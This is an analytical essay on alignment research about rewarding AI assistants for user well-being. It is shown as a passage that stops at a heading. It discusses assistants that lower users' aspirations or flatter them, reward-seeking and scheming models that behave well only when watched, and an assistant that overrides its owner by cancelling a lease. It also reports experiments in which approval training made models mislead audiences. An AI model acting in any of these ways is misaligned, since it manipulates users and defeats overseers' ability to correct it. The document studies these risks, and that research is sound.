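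Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to expect little and sincerely call themselves content. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which applies the debate to young people who had rejected higher education, calls this self-abnegation. Sen and Nussbaum therefore want to assess people's lives by what they are able to do and be, as well as by how they feel.

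One of the two criticisms can apply to an assistant when the other does not. Suppose the assistant shows a user accurate figures for pay in their field, and after some thought the user lowers their aspiration from 8 to 4. The process was open, so Elster would have little to object to. Sen and Nussbaum might still object if pay in that field is low because employers discriminate against people like that user.

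Some adaptation is reasonable. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the fox's. By this test, the violinist's new preferences are rational if the violinist, on reflection, approves of having them. The test works less well when an AI system caused the change, because a system that can lower a person's aspirations may also be able to influence that appraisal.

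### What an informed self would want

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a standard that an assistant could not lower so easily. He imagined an ideal advisor, a version of the person who knows everything relevant about their circumstances, their abilities and the lives open to them, and who reasons without mistakes. What is good for the actual person is what this advisor would want them to want in their actual position. The shopkeeper's advisor already knows that the shop will fail and doesn't need a market trial, but would want the shopkeeper to run one. If a person was content with a 4 only because an assistant had never mentioned better jobs, their advisor would know that.

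David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single advisor could appreciate all the lives it has to compare. Life in a closed religious community may feel as it does partly because its members have known nothing else, and an advisor who has also lived in a city cannot experience it that way. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that these memories would yield one consistent ranking.

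In 1995 Connie Rosati added that so much knowledge and experience would change the advisor's character. After living thousands of lives, a shy person's advisor may be bold and easily bored. It is unclear why the advisor's wishes should have authority over a person who hasn't changed in these ways.

AI developers also face the problem that nobody can consult the advisor. The system would have to predict its advice, and someone would have to decide what information and what kind of reflection the prediction assumes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences do not settle what counts as full information, so the answer has to come from some other view about what matters. More information also cannot always show whether a change of values is an improvement. A person who takes up an art form in order to learn to love it ends up with different values,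 and neither set is simply better informed than the other.

### Reward functions that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge things. An action a then changes both the state of the world, s, and the person who judges it:

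(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can earn a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the mathematics does not determine what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not believe in them at first and gives a reward of −100 for being shown one. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then gives +100 for each further one. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Doing nothing counts as 0. Suppose the system shows him a conspiracy theory at each of five steps. If each step is scored by the reward Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 + 4 × 100, or 300. The total is −500 by his original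 standard and 500 by his final one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose. The table applies each of them to Bob, starting as a non-believer.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Makes him a believer | Changing people can pay |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, for every step | Makes him a believer | Earlier objections count for nothing |
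| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, for every step | Nothing | Would keep a Bob who began as a believer in that state |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | Nothing | No credit for helping him develop better judgement |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Nothing | Often allows little except inaction |
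| Myopic reward | Bob's present one, for the next step only | Nothing | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those he could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Some existing methods roughly match these objectives. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced them. The proposal to ask people months later whether they are glad of some advice also uses a kind of final reward. Waiting gives people time to learn the facts, but it also gives the assistant time to change their standards. The simulated shopping experiments avoided this danger because each customer's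 requirement stayed fixed.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also be dangerous. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it. If his AI assistant motivated him to become one, he would come to hate the life and rate each step of it at −10. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant does not help, because he would still have had the ambition.

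#### Longer and shorter horizons

With a long enough horizon, a system can score higher by lowering the job-holder's aspiration than by improving the job. Suppose that lowering the aspiration takes a month of discouragement, with satisfaction at −20, and that satisfaction is +2 in every month after that. Improving the job gives −1 every month. Over seven months, improving the job scores higher (−7 against −8), but over eight months, lowering the aspiration does (−6 against −8). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people with two possible reward functions who cannot return to the first one. If the best long-run average reward after the change to the second function is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

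Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps producing such headlines because it doesn't account for that loss, which a longer horizon would reveal. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

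#### The price of caution

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow only influence that every version of the person would welcome. A policy π qualifies if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ

where EU is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the qualifying policies, the system must choose one that no other improves on for some θ without making it worse for another.

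The rule works well in the job example. Raising the outcome from 6 to 7 is an improvement whether the person aspires to 8 or to 4. Lowering the aspiration from 8 to 4 does not count as an improvement, because a job rated 6 still scores −2 by the old standard and +2 by the new one. But the rule helps little when the person's possible selves want opposite things. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Ordering the food is worse than inaction by Alice's earlier standard, and talking her out of it may be worse than inaction by her later one.

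Caution also blocks changes that most people would welcome. Suppose Bob's numbers described a child who dislikes the first piano lesson and loves the later ones. The mathematics is the same, but the influence now looks like education, and doing nothing looks overly cautious. Carroll and colleagues also note that retelling Bob's story can change how the influence is judged, and infer that the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. They find that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical.

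Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples in which the system knows how each action changes the person. Real systems would have to learn this, which makes the choice harder. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count as people change.

### Discounting preferences that the system caused

A developer could keep people's preferences as the target but give less weight to those the system itself produced. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives are strict versions of this idea. Kanwal and Tran prefer to allow some influence and limit its size. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They set one limit on the distance between the two at each time and another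 on the sum of these distances.

Suppose the job-holder's aspiration would have stayed at 8, and an assistant lowers it by 1 each month for four months. Its distances from 8 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so a total limit of 6 would rule this out. Kanwal and Tran's limit at each time restricts this distance, although they present it as a limit on speed. With a limit of 1, the aspiration could never fall below 7, however slowly it changed. Their formula also compares averages, so an assistant equally likely to raise the aspiration by 4 or lower it by 4 would count as having no influence.

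Kanwal and Tran add that the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and that people should endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it. The second constraint depends on the person's final preferences, which the system could have changed, so it still needs the limits on influence. They also concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. An assistant that helps a drinker lose the taste for alcohol changes them a great deal relative to that baseline, but that change is the reason for using it.

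### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate. People likewise judge a doctor or a teacher by the standards of the role, and only partly by whether the patient or pupil is pleased.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest what those standards might include. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values change through exploration and reflection but does not manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests. By these standards, an assistant should tell the shopkeeper about the missing estimate of demand and leave the decision to the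 shopkeeper. Quietly talking someone down from an 8 to a 4 would breach the role, even if they later gave the assistant a perfect rating.

The proposal is closer to current practice than it may seem. When paid workers compare answers for RLHF, developers often ask them which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these choices as evidence about a standard. That evidence can be misleading, because a worker may mistake flattery for help, and a model may learn to look like a good assistant to the people who judge it. The standard also does not settle difficult cases such as Alice's, where both instructions come from the person the assistant is supposed to respect.

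### The values behind choices

Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. A record of someone scrolling until two in the morning does not show whether they were enjoying their friends' news or unable to stop. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent what people care about and why, so that the systems can distinguish a change of values from a decline caused by pressure or manipulation.

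In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a way to collect such values. They define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense, because it concerns what the person wants the evening to be.

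A chatbot interviews people about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It condenses the answers into short descriptions called values cards. Other participants then see pairs of cards for a particular situation and say whether one is wiser than the other. One value can be wiser because it includes something another leaves out, or because it shows how to balance two that conflict. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect. These judgments form a network called the moral graph, which records the values people consider wiser in each situation.

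In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about abortion, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. A similar share thought the graph was fair even if their value had not come out as the wisest. These figures show that people accept the method, but not that an assistant built on the graph would serve anyone better, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work.

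The method could help distinguish two people whose aspirations both fall from 8 to 4. One has realised that independence matters more to them than income, and can say what the old standard left out. The other has simply heard every day that nobody earns more. But the interviewer is a language model. Participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, and the interview may have revealed that idea or helped to create it. Edelman and colleagues describe the same risk in long conversations, where it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted.

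### Flourishing as the target

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to aim directly at human flourishing, which covers health, relationships, meaning and character as well as life satisfaction. Their group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as flourishing through commitments that a person has thought about and remains free to revise. An AI agent might faithfully pursue someone's stated goal while gradually making that goal harder for them to change.

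Laukkonen and colleagues propose following users over time to see whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. Because such studies are slow, the researchers also suggest looking for earlier signs, such as changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Another sign is whether the person can later do the task alone. For example, the assistant would be succeeding if a student it helped with one essay wrote the next unaided, but not if the student needed more help each time.

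In the job example, such a target could reward the improvement from 6 to 7 without rewarding the lower aspiration, but only if the developer measured the job separately from the person's opinion of it. If the score includes life satisfaction, lowering the aspiration still raises that part of the score. The quicker signs are also proxies, and an assistant could make people feel more competent without making them more competent. Laukkonen and colleagues do not offer a single measure of flourishing. They expect ideas of the good life to differ between cultures and stages of life, and want individuals and communities to choose their own aims.

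Companies have adopted parts of this goal in the documents that guide their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that fails to serve the user, but accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users rather than flatter them, and in an October 2025 revision it asks them to support users' connections with other people. These documents state the companies' intentions and are not evidence of how the models behave. Asking what a user would endorse on reflection has the same problem as Bruckner's test, because months of using an assistant may affect what a person endorses.

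### The charge of paternalism

Critics can call it paternalistic to train an assistant to serve people's long-term good. The assistant will sometimes resist what users want because of its developer's view of what is good for them. But nobody should interfere with an adult's choices about their own life based on someone else's view of their good. By this argument, developers should not train assistants in this way.

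Such an assistant will sometimes resist, but the charge is stronger against some forms of resistance than others. It is weakest when the assistant tells the shopkeeper that the plan lacks an estimate of demand, because the shopkeeper can still sign the lease. It is stronger when the assistant refuses to help with the lease, though the shopkeeper can find help elsewhere. It is strongest when the assistant hides an available shop from a list of search results, because the shopkeeper does not know there is anything to object to.

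The claim about the developer's view is also partly right. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open who has the right to define flourishing, naming individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Training on quick approval is not neutral either, but an assistant that does what it is told leaves more decisions to the user than one that pursues a theory of the good life. The developer's view would matter less if the assistant worked towards the user's stated aims.

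The principle against interference has exceptions that most people accept. Kanwal and Tran note that public health programmes treat preferences shaped by addiction or misinformation as legitimate targets for change. People often misjudge what will make them better off, but developers can misjudge it too, and they know less about a user's life than the user does. Because a mistaken idea of well-being in a popular assistant would affect millions of people in the same way, there is good reason to keep the principle in most cases.

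#### The reply from user choice

Supporters of training for well-being answer the charge mainly by pointing to consent. Anderson and colleagues, who make their well-being mode optional, add that respecting choice is also practical because people tend to resist heavy-handed guidance. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those aims. They compare a system that users have authorised to a lawyer or doctor, whose client wants expert judgement but keeps the final decision.

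This reply works well for a person who asks for a strict running coach and can dismiss it at any time. The coach may be unpleasant, but the runner chose it and still decides whether to run.

Relying on people's choices works less well when the system can influence them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a system influencing people under the guise of care or expertise, which they don't resist because they don't notice it. Over time, people may stop forming their own reasons or consulting anyone who might disagree. The paper concludes that surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy. Rewarding an assistant for users' later satisfaction would encourage it to cause such changes, since a user who never overrules it and expects little from life gives it high scores.

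Consent also has to come from the person at a particular time. Alice consented to strict guidance, then withdrew her consent. If the assistant obeys her latest instruction, her earlier choice does not protect her against the temptation she foresaw. If it refuses, it holds her to a decision she now rejects. She could have settled the matter in advance, for example by asking that any change of plan take effect only after a day. This would protect her from a passing craving for a burger, but not from an assistant that had spent six months persuading her that her health was not worth the trouble.

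## Does a trained system come to value its reward?

An assistant trained on users' later satisfaction might come to care about the users, their ratings, or neither. Choosing a better reward does not determine which, because a reward affects a model only through the changes that training makes to it.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The simplest way to adjust them with a reward is the policy-gradient update:

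new w = old w + α(R − b)g

Here w is the parameters, α is the learning rate, R is the reward for a reply and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The gradient g is the direction of change that makes this reply more likely. The reward therefore affects only the size of the step and whether it goes along g or against it.

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter w and gives the shopkeeper the candid reply with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0, the candid and encouraging replies are equally likely, and g for the candid reply is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, if the candid reply earns a reward 0.5 points above the baseline, w rises to 0.25 and the probability of that reply rises to 56 per cent. If the reward is 2 points above the baseline, w rises to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent.

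The model writes a reply, a separate program calculates R, and the training software changes the model's parameters. A rat tastes the cheese it learns from, but nothing in this procedure requires the model to detect its reward. The same update would work on a model that had no concept of reward.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this point to attack the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as it can. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

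1. A reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded act.
2. Those computations usually concern the task, and seldom concern reward.
3. Training therefore tends to produce a system that pursues things connected with the task, and does not by default produce one that pursues reward.

In Turner's example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's computations concern the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out what the button does, but this gives it no motive to press the button. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it to care about buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

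Turner also concludes that a reward function does not specify a system's goal. A trainer might reward the robot for walking towards the rubbish to help it learn, without wanting it to value walking.

To make the claim testable, Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A rough human equivalent is a student who would rather get the top mark than understand the subject.

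Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, yet few people make copying their genes their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the trainer rewards a robot for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal.

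Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods end up with the reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Real learners don't do this. For example, a person who never tries an addictive drug doesn't learn how rewarding it is.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's conclusions but limits them to policies trained by current methods. The limit matters because a program built to list its possible actions, predict the reward of each and choose the highest would aim at reward by design.

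### The case for reward-seeking

Turner's second premise is weaker for language models than for the robot. Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so a thought such as "the grader will probably like this" can occur early enough for a reward to strengthen it. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

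Critics go further and argue that a model would earn more reward by thinking about reward than by thinking about the task. Suppose a programming model is rewarded for how many tests its code passes, and one of the tests contains an error. A model that tries to write a correct program will fail that test, while one that tries to get the most reward will notice the error and write code that passes anyway. If the reward-seeking model is capable enough, it will do as well as the other when the reward is sound and better when the reward is flawed.

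Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalise this argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They say that a system seeks X if it tends to choose actions that it predicts will lead to X, a definition that doesn't involve feelings. The more a motive produces behaviour that training strengthens, the more influence it gains. Reward-seeking does this well, but so do two other kinds of motivation. A system might want something beyond training, such as long-term power, and behave well so that its developer will release it unchanged, which Mallen and Shlegeris call scheming. Or it might have a mix of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together happen to earn a high reward.

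A patchwork can be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward. Broad training puts it at a disadvantage, because each new kind of task may need another patch. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this in a toy model, where the average reward on a task is

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Suppose a system reasons about how it will be graded with probability p = 0.01. Its average reward is s₁ = 0.8 when it does and s₀ = 0.5 when it relies on task-specific skills. Training raises the log-odds of p at a rate of p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀), or 0.003, and the log-odds of s₀ at a rate of (1 − p)s₀(1 − s₀), or 0.25, which is about 80 times as fast. By the time s₀ has caught up with s₁, reasoning about the grader no longer brings an advantage.

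Now suppose the system trains on 100 kinds of task. If reasoning about the grader carries over fully between them and the specific skills do not carry over at all, the pushes on p total 0.3, which is more than 0.25. In the simulations, reward-seeking won once there were enough kinds of task, and it needed more of them the rarer it was at the start.

The result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking earns more reward than other skills and transfers at least as well. Nobody has yet shown that real training runs follow these equations. Other habits also transfer widely. Checking facts, for example, helps with a business plan, a medical question and a history essay, and has nothing to do with the grader.

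Continual training may also favour reward-seeking. Suppose the developer stops rewarding thumbs-up ratings and starts rewarding verdicts given six months later. An assistant that aims at whatever earns reward can change as soon as it learns about the new rule, so it loses less reward than an assistant with a habit of pleasing people, which will go on pleasing them until training removes the habit.

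Mallen and Shlegeris allow that training may not produce the motive that best fits the reward. They compare training to updating beliefs on evidence, where the result also depends on the initial beliefs. Many models finish training without using tricks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Developers also test models before release. They can credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act, and a reward-seeker will accept, revealing its motive.

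Such a test would miss a system that aimed to keep its own influence, because that system would turn the offer down. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that aims of this kind are plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking: they are simple, and a system can pursue them in training without roundabout reasoning. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own motives may revise them, and Mallen allows that this could matter more than anything training selects for.

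### Target states and success metrics

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which can mean either a target state that a system acts to bring about or a success metric, a quantity that a learning process uses to score results. When someone goes out for an ice cream, eating it is their target state. The success metric is the brain's reward signal, which taught them to want ice cream and which they may never have heard of.

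In reinforcement learning, reward measures how well the agent does during training. A textbook that describes an agent as maximising reward is right in the sense that training adjusts the agent towards higher scores. Turner denies that the trained system ends up with reward as its goal. These claims are compatible because the first is about how training changes the agent and the second is about what the trained agent pursues.

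Turner and his critics still disagree about capable systems that understand their own training. The critics think such a system is likely to make the success metric its goal, at least if the reward is often flawed and the training is broad. Turner thinks it will more likely keep pursuing things that accompanied reward. No definition of reinforcement learning can settle this, because the answer depends on what the system already tended to think about and which of those thoughts training strengthened.

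People could disagree about whether reward only changes a system or can also be one of its goals. An AI assistant's parameters are usually fixed once people are using it, so it keeps whatever goals it acquired in training, and a reward would no longer change them. A person, by contrast, never stops learning from rewards. Someone choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one has to weigh a reliable meal against the chance of finding a better place. To compare the two, they seem to need a common measure of value that they are trying to increase. On this view, that measure is reward, so a system that kept learning while in use would in one sense have reward as a goal, even if it never formed the aim of being rewarded.

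### Too much training and too little

Steven Byrnes doubted that any available combination of measurements would be safe for a powerful system to maximise. He also thinks the amount of training creates a dilemma. He has in mind future systems that learn a separate estimate of how good each plan is and use it to choose plans, as he believes the brain does. Every reward moves that estimate closer to the reward function, a process that *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) compares to sculpting.

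Too much sculpting makes the system's desires match the reward function, including its flaws. If approving feedback from users is part of the reward, a powerful system may conclude that threatening users is a good way to get it. Too little sculpting leaves the system's desires crude and dependent on accidents, such as which experiences came first. Those desires may also give poor guidance in new situations. Suppose an assistant has learned to favour "flourishing", which it associates with health, savings, friends and pride in one's work. It then has to advise a shopkeeper who is exhausted and in debt but prouder of their work than ever. A person who was unsure would keep thinking about the case and consulting their own reactions. Byrnes doubts that an AI system would have anything as reliable to consult.

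One reader of the essay disagreed, saying that models such as Claude already reason carefully about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from text and training. Byrnes thinks many of these cases are less new than they look, because the internet is full of stories about strange futures and people's reactions to them. It is hard to test in advance whether the intuitions would hold up in a world that no text describes.

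One compromise is to stop training after the system has learned the intended desire but before it has learned to exploit flaws in the reward, which is possible only if it learns the desire first. Byrnes compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people". Neither is clearly simpler, since both require understanding what other people believe. But getting caught leads directly to an annoyed reaction, so he expects a system to learn the second rule earlier, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong rule.

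Byrnes is more interested in how an agent might block some changes to its desires and allow others. People do this when they refuse a cigarette because they don't want to start craving them. An AI system could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. That would be good if it already cared about its users, but dangerous if the developer was trying to correct it.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

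The example of getting caught applies to a large class of rewards. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A trainer who uses such a reward may intend to punish lying, but can punish only the lies they detect.

Suppose a lie earns 2 points, and the trainer deducts 10 points for each lie detected. If the trainer detects one lie in ten, lying earns an average of 1 point (2 − 1). If the trainer detects three in ten, the average falls to −1, which discourages lying in general. But a system that can tell which lies will go undetected still earns 2 points for each of those. Byrnes expects that powerful systems trained this way will eventually learn to behave well only when someone might notice. The argument holds only if the system tries undetected lies often enough in training for the reward to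 strengthen them, which is less likely if it starts out honest.

The shopkeeper's verdict after six months is also a behaviorist reward, however carefully the shopkeeper thinks it over, because it depends on what the shopkeeper can find out. An assistant that successfully hid a mistake would receive the same verdict as one that made no mistake.

A reward can also depend on what the learner is thinking. In Byrnes's example, a person who sees a large spider and shuts their eyes still feels uneasy, because the belief that a spider is near is unpleasant in itself, not just the sight of it. Compassion works similarly, since the thought of a friend's suffering hurts even when the friend is far away and will never know. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns compassion mainly in other people's company and does not unlearn it in their absence. This could explain why most people would refuse to harm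 a distant stranger for a small gain, even in secret.

A developer might imitate this by measuring a model's internal activity and reducing the reward when it contains a pattern associated with deception. In principle, this would distinguish a lie from an honest mistake without anyone checking the facts. But the measurement is another proxy, and training against it could teach the model to deceive without producing the pattern. Byrnes thinks a safe system of the kind he studies needs rewards that depend on thoughts, but that such rewards are not enough to make it safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and he thinks it makes the problem worse.

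### Characters learned from text

Byrnes and Turner mostly discuss motives that reinforcement learning builds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts instead with what a language model has learned from text. To predict how a document continues, a model has to imitate the people in it, so it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

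Suppose that before training the Assistant is 80 per cent likely to be an honest mentor and 20 per cent likely to be a flatterer, and that a mentor would praise a weak business plan in 10 per cent of cases and a flatterer in 90 per cent. If rewarding the praise works like evidence about which character is speaking, the probability of the flatterer rises to 69 per cent (0.18/(0.18 + 0.08)). The Assistant would then also be more likely to admire bad poems and agree with mistaken diagnoses, as a flatterer does. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat training purely as evidence of this kind, but they cite several experiments in which narrow training changed a model's general character.

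What a reward teaches also depends on context. They point out that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. If the shopkeeper has asked for a few encouraging words before the opening, warm praise suggests a helpful character rather than a dishonest one.

A reward based on approval therefore selects for characters whom people approve of. Many of these are kind and competent, so a few misguided ratings may do little harm. Consistently rewarding warmth over truth is more serious, because it favours an insincere character. A reward based on later judgement should select better, since an honest mentor would give the rewarded reply more often. But the training text also contains stories about AI systems obsessed with their reward, so training could select a character that seeks reward.

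Even a well-chosen character may not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn a simple mechanism that switches to another character whenever the user seems to lose interest. The user might talk to a wise mentor on Monday and a playful friend on Tuesday. Both characters would be sincere and neither would want to keep the user engaged, but the system as a whole would pursue engagement.

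Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They expect that much heavier training could give a model aims that belong to no character, but they did not notice the account becoming less accurate in 2025, when such training grew considerably. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the account to three common training techniques. The same uncertainty remains there, because what each technique achieves depends on how much of the model's behaviour its character explains.

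### Three assistants with the same reward

Suppose a developer trains three assistants on ratings that users give after six months, when they have had time to reflect. One assistant comes to care about its users, another comes to aim for high ratings, and the third forms a habit of pointing out serious problems kindly, without aiming at any result. When the shopkeeper presents the business plan, all three point out that it lacks an estimate of demand and suggest an inexpensive trial. The trial goes badly, so the shopkeeper keeps the salaried job and the savings. Six months later, the shopkeeper rates the advice 8 out of 10, whichever assistant gave it.

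The developer cannot tell the assistants apart by their rewards, but they would act differently in other situations.

| Situation | Cares about the user | Aims at the rating | Habit of tactful honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ask for a rating | Gives the same careful advice | Has no reason to take care | Gives the same advice |
| A shop has failed through bad planning, and its owner hopes to hear that the weather was to blame | Explains the mistakes gently | Blames the weather if that will please the owner for good | Explains the mistakes gently |
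| An owner has signed the lease and needs a speech for the opening in ten minutes | Writes the speech and raises the figures later | Writes the speech | Starts with the missing estimate of demand |
| The assistant can send emails in the owner's name | Might cancel a ruinous lease without asking | Might interfere with the follow-up survey | States its concerns |

The assistant that aims at the rating may be hard to expose. If it can't rule out that someone will ask for a rating, it has reason to give careful advice. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise think that a reward-seeker in everyday use might act as though it were still in training. The assistant that aims at the rating also handles the speech better than the honest assistant, because it adapts to what the owner needs at that moment.

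Caring about the user doesn't make an assistant safe either, unless that care includes respect for the user's choices. An assistant that cancels the lease may be right about the shop but wrong to take the decision away from its owner. The honest assistant is the most predictable of the three, but its habit of honesty covers only situations that resemble its training. A real model could have all three motives and follow different ones in different contexts.

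A better proxy can reduce the advantage of aiming at the rating. Suppose the most helpful reply and the best-rated reply differ in 30 of every 100 conversations when users rate replies immediately, but in only 4 when they rate them six months later. If the caring assistant loses 3 points in each of those conversations, the assistant that aims at the rating leads by 90 points under immediate ratings and by 12 under later ratings. The later ratings therefore put much less pressure on the caring assistant to change, and they reward fewer replies that only a flatterer would give.

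However, no proxy can guarantee an assistant's motive. If the later verdict matched the user's benefit in every training conversation, the lead would fall to zero, and all three assistants would still earn the same reward. To tell them apart, the developer has to create situations in which they act differently, such as a conversation that the assistant believes nobody will rate. An assistant that aims for a high rating will pass even this test if it suspects someone is watching.

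## Experiments on how the rewarded proxy shapes a model

Researchers can study what a model learns from a reward by training the model on it and then observing the model in situations where the reward no longer applies. They also need a comparison, such as the same model before training or a copy that earned the same reward under different instructions.

### Customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models were told to stay truthful and wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. GPT‑4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message. Training made the models more likely to produce the version that most of the audience preferred. In the variant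 shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The researchers then tested the models on products, candidates and articles they had not seen in training. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. GPT‑4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation.

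| Task and model | Gain with the audience | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

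In one pitch, a trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description did not mention silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in their posts.

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase El and Zou report, 188.6 per cent more disinformation, is about three extra posts in every hundred. Their abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading, so approval and honesty did not always conflict.

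The preferences came from simulated people, but El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. Every test used the kind of task the models had trained on, so the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to mislead an audience, but not whether the model would also mislead someone who asked it for medical advice.

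### Users who reward bad advice

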